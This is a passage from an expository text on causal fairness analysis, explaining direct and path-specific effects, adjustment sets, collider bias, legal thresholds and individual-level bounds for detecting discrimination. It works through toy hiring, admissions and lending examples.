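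Suppose that if all applicants were highly qualified men, the company would hire 80% of those who would be highly qualified as women and 63⅓% of the rest. The average over all applicants would still be 70%, so the company's table could be the same, and an experiment that set sex and qualification at random would still give CDEs of 0 and 20 points. But the NDE would be 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.32 = 0.12, not 0.08.

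*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) concludes that nobody can verify the assumption, even in principle, without relying on others that are just as problematic. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) adds that randomization cannot enforce it. But Pearl showed that it follows from a graph whose equations have independent disturbances. Someone who reads the graph that way has therefore already accepted the assumption, unlike someone who takes the graph to describe only the results of possible experiments.

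*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) explains that, in the standard theory, the assumption fails when the attribute affects a common cause of the mediator and the decision. Suppose that women take more career breaks, that breaks leave less time to gain qualifications, and that the company also penalizes breaks directly. Y(1, M(0)) then combines two versions of the same person's career: the qualification depends on the breaks they would have taken as a woman, and the rest of the decision depends on the breaks they would have taken as a man. Even if the company's files record every break, they can't show how the two versions are related. The CDE at a given qualification is still identifiable from such files, but neither effect is identifiable if the files don't record breaks.

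An analyst can avoid the problem by treating career breaks as a second mediator and holding both mediators at their natural values. But the direct effect then excludes any deduction the company makes for breaks, and that deduction may be what the applicant is complaining about.

Other definitions avoid the cross-world assumption. One draws each applicant's qualification at random from the women's distribution instead of using the applicant's own M(0). This also gives 8 points here, and *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) defines it alongside the NDE for race and loan denials. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* describes another, which splits the attribute into a component that acts directly on the outcome and one that acts only through the mediator. This split suits hiring, where the first component could be the sex that appears on the application and the second the sex that shaped the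 applicant's education. Putting a man's name on a real woman's application changes only the first, so the employer's reply is an observation of Y(1, M(0)).

### The case for the controlled effect

Maasch and colleagues choose the CDE because they only want to know whether the protected attribute is a direct cause of the decision. A non-zero value of any direct effect shows that it is, so they prefer the one that requires the fewest untestable assumptions and the least knowledge of the graph. They are more cautious about a WCDE of zero, since positive and negative CDEs can cancel out. The startup example shows that the same can happen with the NDE.

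Xu and colleagues avoid counterfactual measures because these require the full causal model and background knowledge about unobserved variables, and their audit agency has neither. It has a causal graph based on regulatory policy and a small number of its own test cases.

The CDE can also reveal a discriminatory rule that the NDE misses. If none of the women who applied to the company were highly qualified, the NDE would be zero, but the CDE at high qualification would still be 20 points because the company would still prefer men among highly qualified applicants. No one could detect this preference from the company's records, which would include no highly qualified women, but someone with access to the hiring rule could.

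An average direct effect can also be large when the effect in a particular group is zero. *Causal Fairness Analysis* describes a second startup, where the NDE is about 9 points in men's favour but the direct effect is zero for the most highly educated applicants. The company defends itself by saying that it mainly wants to hire these applicants. Testing that defence requires estimating the direct effect within this group.

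At this level of detail, the rival definitions give the same value. For women with a recorded qualification m, M(0) is m, so if there is no hidden confounding, the counterfactual direct effect for those women equals the CDE at m. If background variables such as age are also recorded and held fixed, that effect equals the discrimination score. The definitions therefore differ in how they average the scores. The scores are better evidence that a company discriminates and of whom the discrimination affects, while the natural and counterfactual averages are better for working out how much of a gap discrimination explains.

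### Effects along chosen paths

All these measures separate the direct effect from the indirect effects, but an auditor may also want to separate the indirect paths from each other. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, consider a lender whose decisions depend on race, zip code and income. They treat race → zip code → loan as discriminatory redlining and race → income → loan as explainable.

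A path-specific effect is the change in the decision when a change in the attribute is passed along only the chosen paths, while every other path carries the original value. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* that the direct effect is the special case where the only chosen path is the single arrow from the attribute to the decision. For the lender, it is how much approvals would change if someone told the bank that its black applicants were white and nothing else changed.

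Some path-specific effects are not identifiable even when every variable is recorded. If income also affected where people live, the effect along race → income → zip code → loan would require income to have one value when it determines the zip code and another when the bank considers it. Such a variable is called a recanting witness, and career breaks are one in the hiring example. This problem cannot affect the direct arrow from race to the loan decision because there is no variable between them on that path.

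### Direct relative to the graph

Adding personal statements to the admissions graph turned part of gender's direct effect into an indirect one, and adding variables to the hiring graph can do the same. If the hiring graph left out qualification, the company's entire 18-point gap would be a direct effect. Including qualification reduces the NDE to 8 points, and including another variable can reduce it to zero.

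Suppose the company interviews its applicants. Among the highly qualified, 40% of the women and 80% of the men get a good interview score. Among the poorly qualified, scores are unrelated to sex. The company hires 80% of those with a good score and 30% of those with a poor one, whatever their sex. Among the highly qualified, this produces the same hiring rates as before, 50% for women and 70% for men. With interview score in the graph, the direct effect is zero for every combination of qualification and score, and the 20-point difference is now an indirect effect through the score.

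Whether this clears the company depends on why the men scored higher. They may have given better answers, or the interviewers may have scored the same answers lower when a woman gave them. In the second case, the score is itself a discriminatory decision, and holding it fixed hides the discrimination.

One could hold still more variables fixed. Peña assumes that an unmeasured variable, such as the hirer's predisposition to hire the applicant, mediates the direct effect, and argues that this is true in most domains. If an auditor could record that predisposition and hold it fixed, the direct effect of sex would be zero even for an employer who rejected women on principle.

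*Counterfactual fairness* (2020) has the analyst specify which variables are fair to use, because that list determines how much bias there is to remove. In a lending case, the list would usually include income but not the applicant's blood pressure or the race of the applicant's mother. In a lawsuit, the employer usually has an incentive to propose a long list, and the applicant a short one.

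## Which variables to adjust for

An analyst who wants the direct effect of sex on hiring has to hold qualification fixed. A set of variables that satisfies the back-door criterion for sex can't include qualification, because qualification is a descendant of sex. Adjusting for such a set therefore gives the total effect, which is 18 percentage points at the company in the previous section. Adding background variables such as age doesn't help.

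The back-door criterion rules out descendants of the attribute for good reason when the goal is to estimate the total effect. *Probabilistic Evaluation of Sequential Plans from Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (Pearl and Robins, 2013) calls stratifying on a variable that the treatment affects "one of the deadliest sins" in experimental design, because it simulates holding constant something that stands between an action and its consequence. A discrimination score, however, is meant to hold such variables constant. It is the effect of a joint intervention on the attribute and the mediators, so a back-door set for the attribute alone is not enough.

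### From interventions to the parents of the decision

Two more variables make the admissions graph a better test case. The school an applicant attended affects the test score, and both gender and admission affect whether the applicant enrols:

school → test score → admission → enrolment

gender → major → admission

gender → admission

gender → enrolment

The score compares two probabilities of the form P(Y=1 | do(A=a), do(X=x)), where X now consists of major, test score, school and enrolment. Xu and colleagues use the do-calculus to rewrite these probabilities in a form that an auditor can compute from records. They assume at first that no two variables in the graph share a hidden common cause.

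They begin by removing the decision's descendants, which here means enrolment. Rule 3 allows this if enrolment and admission are d-separated in the graph without the arrows into the variables set by intervention. Those are all the variables except admission, so the only arrows left are the ones into admission, and none of them comes from enrolment. Therefore

P(Y=1 | do(gender, major, score, school, enrolment)) = P(Y=1 | do(gender, major, score, school))

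Put plainly, forcing somebody to enrol can't change an admission decision that the committee has already made.

The Markov condition then removes everything except the parents. School affects admission only through the test score, so it makes no difference once the test score is fixed:

P(Y=1 | do(gender, major, score, school)) = P(Y=1 | do(gender, major, score))

Finally, Rule 2 replaces the remaining interventions with observations, one at a time. Take major, once gender has become an observation. Rule 2 requires that gender and test score d-separate major from admission in the graph without the arrows out of major and without the arrows into test score. The only paths left between major and admission start with major ← gender, and conditioning on gender blocks them. The same check works for gender and test score, which gives

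P(Y=1 | do(gender, major, score)) = P(Y=1 | gender, major, score)

This last step works in any graph without hidden common causes. If a path reaches the decision through an arrow into it, the variable just before the decision is a parent. All the parents are in the conditioning set, and this one is not a collider on the path because its arrow points to the decision, so the path is blocked. If a path reaches the decision through one of its children, it must contain a collider, because otherwise the arrows would lead from the decision back to one of its own causes. That collider is a descendant of the decision and is not in the conditioning set, so this path is blocked too.

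With pa standing for the values of the decision's parents other than A, the score is

P(Y=1 | A=1, pa) − P(Y=1 | A=0, pa)

For the toy university, this means comparing men and women with the same major and test score. Men and women had equal admission rates in each of the four groups, so every score is zero.

The result above can also be derived more briefly. An intervention removes the factor of each variable it sets from the joint distribution. *Efficient adjustment sets for population average treatment effect estimation* (Rotnitzky and Smucler, 2019) gives the general formula. Setting every variable except the decision Y leaves only the factor P(y | parents of Y). Pearl stated this result in 2001. The longer derivation is still useful because it shows which assumption each step needs.

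### Hidden causes and redundant variables

Suppose parental wealth affects both an applicant's school and choice of major, and the university has no record of it. Wealth is then a hidden common cause, but it affects admission only through variables that the university records. Xu and colleagues prove that an auditor can still estimate the direct effect despite such hidden variables, if the auditor knows all the direct causes of the decision and adjusts for them.

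A hidden direct cause is more serious. If the committee reads recommendation letters that nobody keeps, and applicants to some majors tend to have better letters, the letters link major to admission in a way the auditor can't block. A direct cause unrelated to the other variables, such as the committee's mood, only adds to the random disturbance. Hidden causes can also make a variable look like a parent of the decision when it isn't one, because it stays correlated with the decision whichever recorded variables the auditor adjusts for. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, adjusting for such a false parent opens a path that runs through two hidden variables back to the protected attribute, and adjusting for another recorded variable on that path closes it.

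Adding indirect causes to the full set of parents does not bias the score. An agency that can't tell whether the committee looks at test scores or at the reputation of the applicant's school can adjust for both. Besides the parents, it can adjust for any variable that is not a descendant of the decision.

Enrolment shows why the adjustment set must exclude descendants. Every enrolled student was admitted, so among enrolled students the admission rate is 100% for both sexes, however much the committee discriminated. Most descendants reveal less about the decision than enrolment does, but they can still distort the score. Xu and colleagues simulated five datasets of 50,000 records, each containing a variable that the protected attribute and the decision both affect. The estimated direct effects were off by about 0.15 with this variable in the adjustment set and by about 0.07 without it. According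 to the theorem, the estimates without it should have no bias, so the remaining error must have another source.

### Block sets

Zhang and colleagues reach the same result with a test that needs no do-calculus. They delete only the arrow from A to Y, then look for a set B that d-separates A from Y in the altered graph and contains no descendant of Y. They call this a block set. If A had no direct effect on Y, the altered graph would be the true one, and A and Y would be independent within each stratum of B. Any difference in Y between values of A within a stratum must therefore come from the deleted arrow.

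The two block sets in the original four-variable admissions graph are major alone and major together with test score. Test score alone is not a block set because it leaves the path through major open, which is why comparing applicants with similar test scores produced a misleading ten-point gap.

Different block sets can still give different answers. Zhang and colleagues made up a second set of figures for the same university:

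| Major and test score | Women applying | Women's admission rate | Men applying | Men's admission rate | Difference (men − women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS, low | 450 | 30% | 150 | 36% | +6 points |
| CS, high | 300 | 50% | 100 | 40% | −10 points |
| EE, low | 600 | 40% | 200 | 45% | +5 points |
| EE, high | 300 | 60% | 100 | 50% | −10 points |

The university admits 43% of each sex overall, 38% of each in CS and 47% of each in EE, so an auditor who adjusts only for major finds no difference between the sexes. Yet the university favours men among applicants with low scores and women among applicants with high scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a university might reject some strong male applicants to refute a claim of discrimination against women.

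Must an auditor then check every block set? With many variables there could be an enormous number of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that checking the parents is enough. Let Δ(b) be the risk difference in stratum b of a block set, let Δ(q) be the risk difference in stratum q of the parents other than A, and let q′ be the values of those parents that the block set leaves out. Then

Δ(b) = Σ_q′ P(q′ | b) · Δ(q)

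This is because men and women in the same stratum of a block set must have the same distribution of the missing parents. If they didn't, an open path would run from A to a missing parent and on to the decision, and B would not be a block set. Because the distribution is the same for both sexes, the difference between their admission rates is a weighted average of the differences in the finer strata.

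In CS, 60% of applicants of each sex have low scores, so the difference for the major as a whole is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 10 = −0.4 points. In EE, two thirds have low scores, so the difference is ⅔ × 5 − ⅓ × 10 = 0.

An average can't be further from zero than all of its components, so if every difference in the parents' strata is below the legal threshold, every difference in any other block set is too. The reverse doesn't hold. As the figures for CS and EE show, a coarser block set can miss discrimination that is visible in the parents' strata. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the average difference over the whole population is the same for all block sets (here about −0.2 points), and that the spread around it is never greater than for the parents.

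### Holding only the mediators fixed

A court may want to know how a company treats highly qualified applicants in general, without a separate figure for every age. This calls for fixing the mediators M and averaging over the confounders S. Maasch and colleagues give the usual formula:

CDE(m) = Σ_s [P(Y=1 | A=1, s, m) − P(Y=1 | A=0, s, m)] · P(s)

It requires that S account for all confounding between A and Y, and also between M and Y once A is known.

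The weights P(s) are the distribution of S among all applicants, not just those with M=m. Suppose men have a 20-point advantage among younger applicants and a 20-point disadvantage among older ones, whatever their qualification. Half of all applicants are young, but only a fifth of the highly qualified ones are. The CDE at high qualification is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 0, because it describes what would happen if everyone were highly qualified. The average score among the applicants who are highly qualified is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 20 = −12 points. The second figure seems more relevant to a lawsuit about those applicants.

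The formula fails when the attribute affects one of the confounders, as with career breaks in the previous section. Suppose half of the women and a tenth of the men have taken a break, and that 20% of people with a break and 60% of people without one are highly qualified. Among the highly qualified, the company hires 70% of those without a break and 40% of those with one, whatever their sex. There are equal numbers of men and women. An analyst who wants the effect of sex at high qualification could do three things with breaks:

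| Treatment of career breaks | Women's hiring rate | Men's hiring rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 62.5% | 68.9% | 6.4 points |
| Give both sexes the same share of breaks (30%) | 61% | 61% | 0 |
| Give each sex its own share of breaks (50% and 10%) | 55% | 67% | 12 points |

Ignoring breaks gives the wrong answer because highly qualified people are less likely to have taken one. Only a quarter of the highly qualified women have had a break, compared with half of all women, so the comparison misses much of the penalty. Giving both sexes the same share of people who have had a break holds breaks fixed along with qualification. The remaining difference between men and women is the discrimination score, which is zero because the company treats men and women with the same history alike.

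The last row answers a different question: how would hiring differ by sex if everyone were highly qualified but took career breaks as they do now? This is the CDE with qualification as the only mediator held fixed, and it counts the penalty for breaks as part of the direct effect. To compute it, one uses the g-formula that James Robins introduced in 1986. With L for career breaks,

P(Y=1 | do(A=a), do(M=m)) = Σ_l P(Y=1 | a, l, m) · P(l | a)

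The only change from ordinary adjustment is that P(l | a) replaces P(l), so breaks can respond to sex but not to qualification.

Pearl and Robins derived the graphical conditions for such formulas with successive medical treatments in mind. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug against pneumonia to an AIDS patient, and a second doctor sets a later dose after seeing whether the patient caught pneumonia. Pneumonia is then a consequence of the first treatment and a cause of the second. Sex and qualification play the same two roles here. Their criterion takes the interventions in order and looks for a set of variables for each:

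- S₁ contains no descendant of A, and blocks the back-door paths from A to Y in the graph without the arrows into M;
- S₂ contains no descendant of M, and together with A and S₁ blocks the back-door paths from M to Y.

S₂ may contain descendants of A, which is what makes room for career breaks. If both sets exist,

P(Y=1 | do(A=a), do(M=m)) = Σ P(Y=1 | a, m, s₁, s₂) · P(s₁) · P(s₂ | a, s₁)

In the hiring example, S₁ is empty and S₂ is career breaks. No single set works for ordinary adjustment, because omitting career breaks confounds qualification with hiring and including them blocks part of the effect. *Adjustment Identification Distance* (2024) points out more generally that some effects of joint interventions are identifiable even though no adjustment set gives them.

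The records also have to include people with the relevant combinations of characteristics. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) examines the effect a programme for bipolar patients would have if they all used health services at the highest level. This requires that patients with every combination of background and symptom management have some chance of reaching that level. Similarly, some women and some men who took career breaks must be highly qualified. If none were, the records couldn't show how the company would treat highly qualified people who had taken career breaks.

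### A mediator that is also a collider

So far we have assumed that the auditor has records of whatever links the mediator to the decision. Without those records, adjusting for the mediator can make the estimate of the direct effect worse.

Suppose a firm has a management track. Half of its men and half of its women are talented, but the firm's files don't record talent. All men get onto the track, while women get onto it only if they are talented. The firm promotes everyone who is talented and nobody else. Let A be sex (1 for men), U talent, M the track and Y promotion. Then U is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independent of A, M=1 if A=1 or U=1, and Y=U. Neither sex nor the track affects promotion, so the true discrimination score is zero.

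An auditor who compares men and women on the track sees something very different. Half of the men there are talented, so the firm promotes 50% of them. All of the women are talented, so the firm promotes 100% of them. The estimated score is 0.50 − 1.00 = −0.50, which looks like severe discrimination against men. (Off the track there are no men, so no comparison is possible.)

The error comes from the path sex → track ← talent → promotion. The track is a collider on this path, so holding it fixed opens the path. In this example, the firm discriminates against women when it selects people for the track. The women who get onto the track are therefore more talented, on average, than the men on it, and a fair promotion decision appears to favour them.

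The same bias can hide real discrimination in promotions. Suppose the firm promotes all talented men but only half of the talented women. On the track, it promotes 50% of the men and 50% of the women, so the estimated score is zero. But the track still has no effect, and the firm promotes half of all men and only a quarter of all women, so the true score is 25 points.

In this example the auditor could leave the track out, but only because it doesn't affect promotion. If it did, comparing all men with all women would give the total effect, including the part that runs through the track. Traag and Waltman (2022) describe this dilemma in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*. Adjusting for the mediator opens a path that isn't causal, while not adjusting leaves the indirect effect in the estimate. If the common cause is unobserved, they see no straightforward way to identify the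 direct effect.

More records of the same kind wouldn't help. A second firm, in which talent plays no role, could put all men and a random half of the women on the track, then promote every woman on the track, no woman off it, and a random half of the men. Its records would look the same as the first firm's did before the change to its promotion policy, but in the second firm the score of −50 points on the track is correct.

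Traag and Waltman also warn against what the statistician Richard McElreath calls "causal salad", which means controlling for every variable that might be relevant and treating any remaining gap as causal. Controlling for the management track would be an obvious example. Controlling for department at Berkeley could be another, if women applied to some departments only when their applications were stronger than men's and the records didn't show that difference.

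If the first firm did record talent, adjusting for it alone would give the right answer, because talent is the only parent of promotion. The firm promotes 100% of talented men and women and 0% of the others. Adjusting for the track as well would cause no bias, but it would split the untalented into a group with only men and a group with only women, so the auditor could no longer compare untalented men with untalented women.

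### Choosing among valid sets

Valid adjustment sets for the same effect all lead to the same value as the number of records grows, but some get there faster. *Finite sample-optimal adjustment sets in linear Gaussian causal models* (2025) gives a formula that shows why. If all relationships are linear with normally distributed disturbances, and the analyst estimates the effect of A by least-squares regression with adjustment set K, then the variance of the estimate in a large sample of n records is approximately

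(variance of Y that A and K leave unexplained) / (n × variance of A that K leaves unexplained)

Adjusting for a variable that helps predict the decision makes the estimate more precise, because it reduces the numerator of the estimate's variance. If the variable helps predict the protected attribute, adjusting for it reduces the denominator and makes the estimate less precise.

Admission is a yes-or-no outcome, but the formula is still a useful guide. With the first set of figures for the toy university, major alone and major with test score are both valid sets. With 2,000 applicants, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 2.5 points with major alone. Adding test score lowers it to about 2.4 points, because test score helps predict admission and is unrelated to gender. If the auditor also adjusted for height, which the committee never sees, this would cause no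 bias because height has no effect on admission. But if height explained half of the remaining variation in gender, the standard error would rise to 3.4 points.

*Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment* (2019) turns this into a rule for choosing the best set from the graph alone. The rule starts with the variables on the causal paths from the treatment to the outcome, including the outcome but not the treatment. The optimal set consists of their parents, except the treatment and its descendants along those paths. In linear models, adjusting for this set gives the smallest large-sample variance of any valid set, and the set is valid whenever any valid set exists. Rotnitzky and Smucler proved that it remains optimal without linearity, for estimators that make no assumptions about the form of the relationships. The treatment can be several variables, so the rule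 also covers direct effects. If the treatment is A together with all the mediators, the only variable left on the causal paths is the decision, so the optimal set is the decision's other parents.

The parents of the decision are useful to adjust for because they predict the decision. The common warning against adjusting for parents concerns the parents of the treatment, which mostly predict the treatment. *Adjustment Identification Distance* describes the treatment's parents as close to the least efficient valid set, and *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (2025) also advises against them. *On efficient adjustment in causal graphs* (2020) gives a worked example in which the optimal set is more efficient than the treatment's parents, with or without linearity.

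Adjusting only for the decision's parents can greatly reduce the variance of the estimate. Maasch and colleagues simulated data in which both the parents and the full list of recorded variables were valid adjustment sets. Adjusting for the full list made the variance 7.8 to 9.6 times higher in a linear model and at least 12.6 times higher in a nonlinear one. In the linear model, an auditor who adjusted for the full list would need roughly eight to ten times as many records to get the same precision.

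For problems like the one with career breaks, which need the g-formula, there may be no choice of variables that is always the most precise. Rotnitzky and Smucler construct two sets of probabilities that fit the same graph, and a different choice is the most precise in each. In such cases, the auditor can use the graph to find the valid choices, but must also know something about the probabilities to find the most precise one.

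## What the score says about one person

Once an auditor has chosen the adjustment set, they can score a case by looking up the right group of applicants. For example, in the second set of figures for the toy university, a woman applied to computer science (CS) with a low test score. Major and test score are the decision's other parents, so her stratum is everyone with the same major and score band. The university admitted 30% of the 450 women in this stratum and 36% of the 150 men, so her discrimination score is 0.36 − 0.30 = 0.06. If the score reaches a threshold τ, the auditor treats it as evidence of discrimination.

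### Where the threshold comes from

Zhang and colleagues attribute their five-point threshold (τ = 0.05) to Britain's *Sex Discrimination Act 1975*, but the Act, which Parliament has since repealed, defines discrimination without any percentage. The score measures direct discrimination, which occurs under the Act if an employer, on the ground of her sex, treats a woman "less favourably than he treats or would treat a man", by any amount. The Act compares proportions only when defining indirect discrimination, where the share of women who can comply with a requirement has to be "considerably smaller" than the share of men. It does support comparing people within a stratum, because it requires that the relevant circumstances of the man and the woman be the same or not materially different.

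The 5% figure may instead come from a court case. In 1998 the Court of Appeal found that a new roster for London Underground train operators was indirectly discriminatory. According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1998), 100% of the men and 95.2% of the women could comply with it. XpertHR's *Sex discrimination* gives the numbers as 2,023 men and 21 women, so one woman could not comply. According to the law firm Thompsons' summary, *London Underground Limited v Edwards (No.2) Court of Appeal 21 May 1998*, the court accepted a difference of about 5% as enough in this case but declined to set a rule of thumb for small differences. The gap was 4.8 points, so a fixed threshold of five points would have reversed the result.

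American law has numerical rules, including the 80% rule. *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (Romei and Ruggieri, 2013) describes another from a jury selection case, under which the number of people selected from the protected group must not fall three standard deviations below the number expected from a random draw. Romei and Ruggieri found no strict threshold in European Union law.

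These rules can give different results for the same applicants. In the low-scoring CS stratum, the gap of six points exceeds the five-point threshold, but the women's admission rate is 83% of the men's, which satisfies the 80% rule. The university admitted 189 people from this stratum, 135 of them women. A random draw would have included about 142 women, so the shortfall is only 1.1 standard deviations. (A later section covers how much of a gap could be sampling noise.) The result can also depend on whether a gap equal to the threshold τ counts. Zhang and colleagues count it, and the gap among low-scoring applicants to electrical engineering (EE) is exactly five points. If they had required a gap greater than τ, the 600 women in that stratum would have had no claim.

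A score above a threshold does not settle a case. Romei and Ruggieri report common agreement that statistics are only prima facie evidence, which the respondent can rebut, for example with an objective justification.

### Effects that cancel out

If the auditor reports only the average score for the whole university, about −0.2 points, no threshold in use would flag it. But the four strata have scores of +6, −10, +5 and −10 points, so the gap is at least five points in every applicant's stratum. If the university had admitted women at the men's rate in each stratum, it would have admitted 57 more women with low test scores and 60 fewer with high ones. The total number of women admitted would have fallen by only three, but at least 117 decisions would have been different.

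The number could be higher than 117 because effects can also cancel out within a stratum.

### Inside a stratum

*Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) defines the effect for one individual as the decision that person would get as a member of the comparison group minus the decision they would get as a member of the protected group. With admission as 1 and rejection as 0, this difference can only be 1, 0 or −1, so a score of 0.06 can't be the effect of sex on any one decision. The paper averages these differences over everyone. The score is the same kind of average, taken over a stratum and with the other variables held fixed.

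The score also describes women before the university decides, but a woman who has been rejected wants to know how likely it is that she would have got in as a man with the same major and test score.

The women in her stratum fall into four types. The university would admit some whatever their sex and reject some whatever their sex. It would admit others only if they were men, and others only if they were women. Let c be the share it would admit either way, m the share it would admit only as men, and f the share it would admit only as women. The admission rates then give two equations:

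c + f = 0.30

c + m = 0.36

The second equation uses the men's admission rate to predict what the women's rate would be if they were men. This is justified if the men and women in the stratum don't differ, on average, in anything else that affects admission, and the graph implies that they don't. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives m − f = 0.06, so m is between 0.06 (if f is zero) and 0.36 (if c is zero).

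The women who would have been admitted only if they were men are all among the 70% whom the university rejected. They therefore make up between 0.06/0.70 = 8.6% and 0.36/0.70 = 51% of the rejected women, or between 27 and 162 of the 315. We can't narrow this range using the admission rates.

With p₀ for the women's admission rate and p₁ for the men's, the general bounds are

max(0, (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ P(admitted as a man | rejected as a woman) ≤ min(1, p₁/(1 − p₀))

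Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived bounds of this kind in 2000 for any cause and outcome with two values each.

To see why the range is so wide, suppose each applicant in the stratum draws a lottery number from 1 to 100, and women get in if they draw 30 or lower.

- If men get in with numbers up to 36, then a rejected woman would have got in as a man only if she drew a number from 31 to 36. That is 6 of the 70 losing numbers, or 8.6%.
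- If men get in with numbers from 65 to 100, she would have got in with 36 of the 70 losing numbers, or 51%.
- If she would have drawn a new number as a man, her chance would have been 36%.

All three lotteries produce the same admission rates. The number stands for whatever affects the decision but isn't in the file, such as an essay or the committee's mood.

Even the sign of the score doesn't show whether a particular applicant was discriminated against. Among high-scoring applicants to CS, the university admitted 50% of the women and 40% of the men, so the score is −0.10. The probability that a rejected woman in this stratum would have been admitted had she been a man is between 0% and 80%. There may have been no woman in the stratum who lost a place because of her sex, but most of the rejected women could have, if an even larger number of other women gained a place because of theirs.

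### Narrowing the range

Data on more applicants of the same kind would make the estimates of the 30% and the 36% more precise, but the bounds would still be 8.6% and 51%.

If we assume that being male never hurts an applicant, then f is zero and exactly 8.6% of the rejected women in the low-scoring CS stratum would have got in as men. Records can sometimes show that this assumption is false, but never that it is true. Here they show it is false for the two high-scoring strata, where women have the higher admission rate. That makes it hard to justify for low-scoring applicants to the same university, unless there is some reason the committee would treat the two groups so differently.

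A better approach is to record more of what the committee looks at. Suppose it also reads an essay, and half of the men and half of the women in the low-scoring CS stratum write a strong one. Among those with strong essays, the university admits 60% of the women and 72% of the men. It admits nobody with a weak essay. The overall rates are still 30% and 36%, but the bounds are now much more informative:

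| Essay | Women | Rejected women | Would have got in as men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 225 | 90 | 27 to 90 (30% to 100%) |
| Weak | 225 | 225 | 0 |
| Both | 450 | 315 | 27 to 90 (8.6% to 29%) |

Without the essays, every rejected woman in this stratum has the same score and bounds. Including the essays shows that most of these women would have been rejected as men too, while the others have a much stronger case than the original score suggested. The original score of 0.06 is an average over these two very different groups, but leaving out the essay did not bias it, because the essay is unrelated to sex, major and test score.

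If the file contains everything the decision depends on, every admission rate is 0% or 100%, and the score is the applicant's own effect. This is unrealistic for a committee, but an auditor with access to a classifier can change the recorded sex in one application and run the classifier again.

### Comparing a person with similar people

Several other methods aim to detect discrimination against an individual. Most derive from situation testing, a kind of field experiment that Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016) describe in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*. Investigators match pairs of testers on every characteristic that may affect the outcome except one, such as race, and send both testers in each pair to apply for the same apartment or job.

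In 2011 Luong and colleagues adapted the idea to existing records. For each woman, their method finds the k most similar women and the k most similar men, and compares the two groups' rejection rates. The usual distance measure, also used in *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025), averages the differences over all the attributes. The difference in a categorical attribute is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't, and the difference in a numerical attribute is divided by that attribute's range. If the attributes are major and test score, an applicant to the same major whose score differs by a tenth of the range is at a distance of (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.05, and one with the same score but a different major is at a distance of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

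This holds the listed attributes approximately fixed. It requires a list of relevant attributes, a measure of distance and a choice of k, but no causal graph. If the attributes are the decision's other parents, and all the neighbours match exactly, the result estimates the discrimination score. But if the list also includes height, which the committee never sees, a woman's neighbours may resemble her in height but have quite different test scores.

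Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, use a causal graph to deal with this problem. They measure similarity using the graph and the size of each attribute's effect on the decision, so attributes that don't affect the decision need not influence who counts as similar. The method still holds the relevant attributes approximately fixed, but the analyst has to know the graph.

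Neighbours can still differ in ways that matter, so Qureshi and colleagues reweight the men in a woman's neighbourhood. They first fit a logistic regression to estimate the propensity score e, the probability that someone with given characteristics is a woman. Each man then gets a weight of e/(1 − e), so men whose characteristics are more typical of women count for more.

Suppose that in one neighbourhood, 32 of 40 women and 8 of 40 men have low test scores. The committee rejects three quarters of low-scoring applicants and a quarter of high-scoring ones, whatever their sex. It therefore rejects 26 of the women and 14 of the men, a gap of 30 percentage points. If the propensity score is 0.8 for low-scoring people and 0.2 for high-scoring people, low-scoring men get a weight of 4 and high-scoring men a weight of 0.25. The weighted rejection rate for men is then (6 × 4 + 8 × 0.25)/(8 × 4 +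 32 × 0.25) = 26/40, the same as the rate for women.

The comparison holds fixed the distribution of the chosen characteristics among the neighbours, and the hard part is choosing them. Qureshi and colleagues start with variables that correlate strongly with both sex and the decision, drop those that are almost equivalent to sex, and let an expert make the final selection. The expert's judgement matters more than the correlations, because the management track from the previous section correlates with both sex and promotion and so would be a candidate, even though adjusting for it made a fair promotion decision look like discrimination against men. Qureshi and colleagues also warn that a remaining gap may come from omitted variables rather than discrimination.

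Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2015), in *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination*, use a network with a node for each value of each attribute, such as "female" or "low test score". An arrow can run from one value to another only if the first makes the second more likely and does not come later in time. An algorithm then removes the arrows that add too little to the fit. Each remaining arrow's weight is the difference the first value makes to the probability of the second.

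A person's score comes from a version of PageRank, the algorithm developed to rank web pages. A random walk starts from the person's attribute values, follows arrows with probability proportional to their weights, and occasionally returns to those values. The score is the time the walk spends at rejection divided by the total time it spends at either decision.

The individual score for a woman doesn't hold her other characteristics fixed or compare her with a man. If the only arrow in the network leading out of her values runs from "low test score" to "rejected", she gets a score of 1, the highest possible, even though her sex had nothing to do with the decision. A man with the same test score also gets 1. For groups, Bonchi and colleagues calculate what share of the walks to rejection pass through a legitimate attribute. Without a similar correction, the individual score is better described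 as a measure of how strongly someone's characteristics point to rejection than as a measure of discrimination.

### Comparing a person with a counterpart

The discrimination score compares a woman with men who have the same major and test score. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares her with the man she would have been, who may have chosen a different major. A classifier is counterfactually fair to her if it makes the same decision about her and that man.

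Constructing this counterpart takes three steps, which Alvarez and Ruggieri set out:

- Abduction uses her record to infer her disturbances, the unobserved factors in each equation of the causal model.
- Action sets her sex to male.
- Prediction runs the equations again with the same disturbances, so that everything sex affects can change.

In one example, a bank's classifier rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. According to the causal model, she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852 if she were a man. The classifier uses only salary and balance, so every discrimination score is zero. But the classifier is counterfactually fair to her only if it would also reject an applicant with the higher salary and balance.

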